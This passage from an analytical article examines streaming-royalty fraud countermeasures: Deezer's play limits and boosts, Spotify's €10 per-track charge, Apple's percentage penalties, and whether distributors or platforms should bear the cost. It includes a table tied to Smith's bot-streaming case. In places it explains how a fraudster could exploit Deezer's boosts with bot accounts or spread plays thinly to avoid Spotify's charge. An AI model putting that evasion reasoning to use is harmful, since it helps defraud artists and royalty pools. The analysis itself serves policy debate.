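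A lower limit would remove the remaining profit but affect more real listeners. In this example, a $4 account breaks even at 800 counted plays and a $2.83 account at 566, which is below Deezer's average. In RouteNote's *Deezer’s CEO reveals new dimension to royalty changes*, Deezer's then chief executive says that 1,000 streams capture "90-plus percent" of a typical user's behaviour. Jensen, who studies the economics of music streaming, expects that the industry will have to keep modifying its payment systems as listening changes.

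Deezer also gives double weight to streams that a listener actively seeks out, and to artists with more than 1,000 streams a month from at least 500 people. A stream that qualifies for both boosts counts four times. These boosts could help a fraudster, since 500 bot accounts can qualify an invented artist for the second boost by averaging just over two plays each a month, and software can search for songs by name to get the first. If Deezer applies the boosts after the limit, the fraudster recovers some of the lost profit.

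The limit reduces what an artist earns from devoted fans who play music all day. Complete Music Update reports that critics call Deezer's thresholds and Spotify's minimum a "reverse Robin Hood", because both favour artists who are already popular. Songwriters in France also complain that when a little-known singer covers a successful writer's song, the writer misses the boost because the singer has too few listeners.

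### Charges for artificial streams

If a streaming service only withholds royalties on a fake stream, the fraudster loses nothing except what he paid for the account. Spotify and Apple therefore also charge penalties.

Spotify charges labels and distributors for each track with flagrant artificial streaming. The distributor FUGA puts the charge at €10 per track per month. The charge applies when more than 90 per cent of a track's streams in a month are artificial, according to DigDis' *Artificial streaming on Spotify*.

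Apple's penalty is a percentage of what the false streams would have earned. 9to5Mac's *Apple Music doubles the penalty for fraudulent streaming* reports that the company has doubled its rates, which now range from 10 to 50 per cent. If Apple catches false streams worth $100,000, it withholds the $100,000 and can charge another $50,000.

These penalties affect a thinly spread catalogue very differently. The table uses the same three catalogue sizes as the earlier projection of Smith's income. The last two columns show the share of songs a platform would have to catch to wipe out his income if it withheld those songs' royalties and added the charge. For simplicity, the figures assume that a euro equals a dollar and that the accounts cost nothing.

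| Songs | Monthly royalties per song | Share to catch with a €10 charge | Share to catch with a 50% penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $992.16 | 99% | 67% |
| 10,000 | $9.92 | 50% | 67% |
| 300,000 | $0.33 | 3% | 67% |

Spreading the plays across many songs made Smith's fraud harder to notice, but under Spotify's charge it would also have made each detection much more expensive relative to what a song earned. A €10 charge on one song cancels the royalties from about 30 songs that earn 33 cents each. Apple's penalty is a percentage, so it stays the same however the plays are spread. Doubling its top rate from 25 to 50 per cent lowered the share of fraudulent plays Apple must catch to make fraud unprofitable from 80 to 67 per cent. A fraudster who usually escapes detection can therefore still make money.

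Spotify's advantage depends on how it applies its charge for artificial streaming. Spotify says it charges only when the rate is very high, and FUGA says the activity must be detected "at scale". If that excludes songs with only 66 plays a month, a fraudster who spreads streams thinly across many songs would avoid the charge.

A flat charge can also penalise honest artists with small audiences. If a song has 50 real plays in a month and a stranger's bots add 500, nearly 91 per cent of its streams are artificial. The same 500 plays would be a negligible share of a hit song's streams. EmuBands' *How to Avoid Spotify Penalty Fines* reports that bots have played real artists' tracks through Spotify playlists without the artists' knowledge, and that these cases ended in a €10 fine.

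### Who should bear the cost

Platforms send their charges to distributors, which generally pass them on to their customers. TuneCore takes Spotify's €10 charge per song from the customer's balance or charges the customer's card. This works with an ordinary musician, but a fraudster can withdraw his money, cancel the card and disappear. If Spotify charged for all 300,000 songs in a catalogue like Smith's, the distributor could owe €3 million for a single month.

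An anonymous distribution executive objects to this arrangement in Music Business Worldwide's *Streaming platforms must shoulder more responsibility in the fight against fraud*, because distributors face takedowns and withheld royalties for fraud they could not see. Platforms can see IP addresses, devices and listening patterns, while distributors mainly see a customer's documents, recordings and royalty statements. The executive argues that platforms should share warning signs immediately, explain why they remove tracks, and match each company's liability to the data it has.

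Spotify says its charges discourage distributors from working with known bad actors. Smith's history partly supports this, because he kept finding distributors after the first one questioned him. A distributor facing large charges would have had more reason to ask why one musician was uploading thousands of songs a week.

But the platforms, not the distributors, sold Smith his bot accounts, and they kept about a third of the subscription fees. Charging only distributors gives platforms less reason to check new family plans, although only platforms can see who signs up. A fairer division would make distributors responsible for suspicious uploads and platforms responsible for suspicious accounts. Platforms could, for example, return their share of a bot account's fees to the royalty pool. They would then earn nothing from the account, although this would not make fraud less profitable for the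 person running it.

IMPALA supports penalties if there are safeguards against punishing genuine artists. It reports that platforms sometimes make mistakes, and that a label trying to correct one can be sent back and forth between its distributor and the platform. It wants platforms to give clearer reasons for removing streams and to cooperate against offenders who move from one service to another. Its digital committee analysed an artificial streaming campaign that one label ran as a test. Spotify found and removed the streams, and under the current rules the label's distributor would have had to pay for the experiment.
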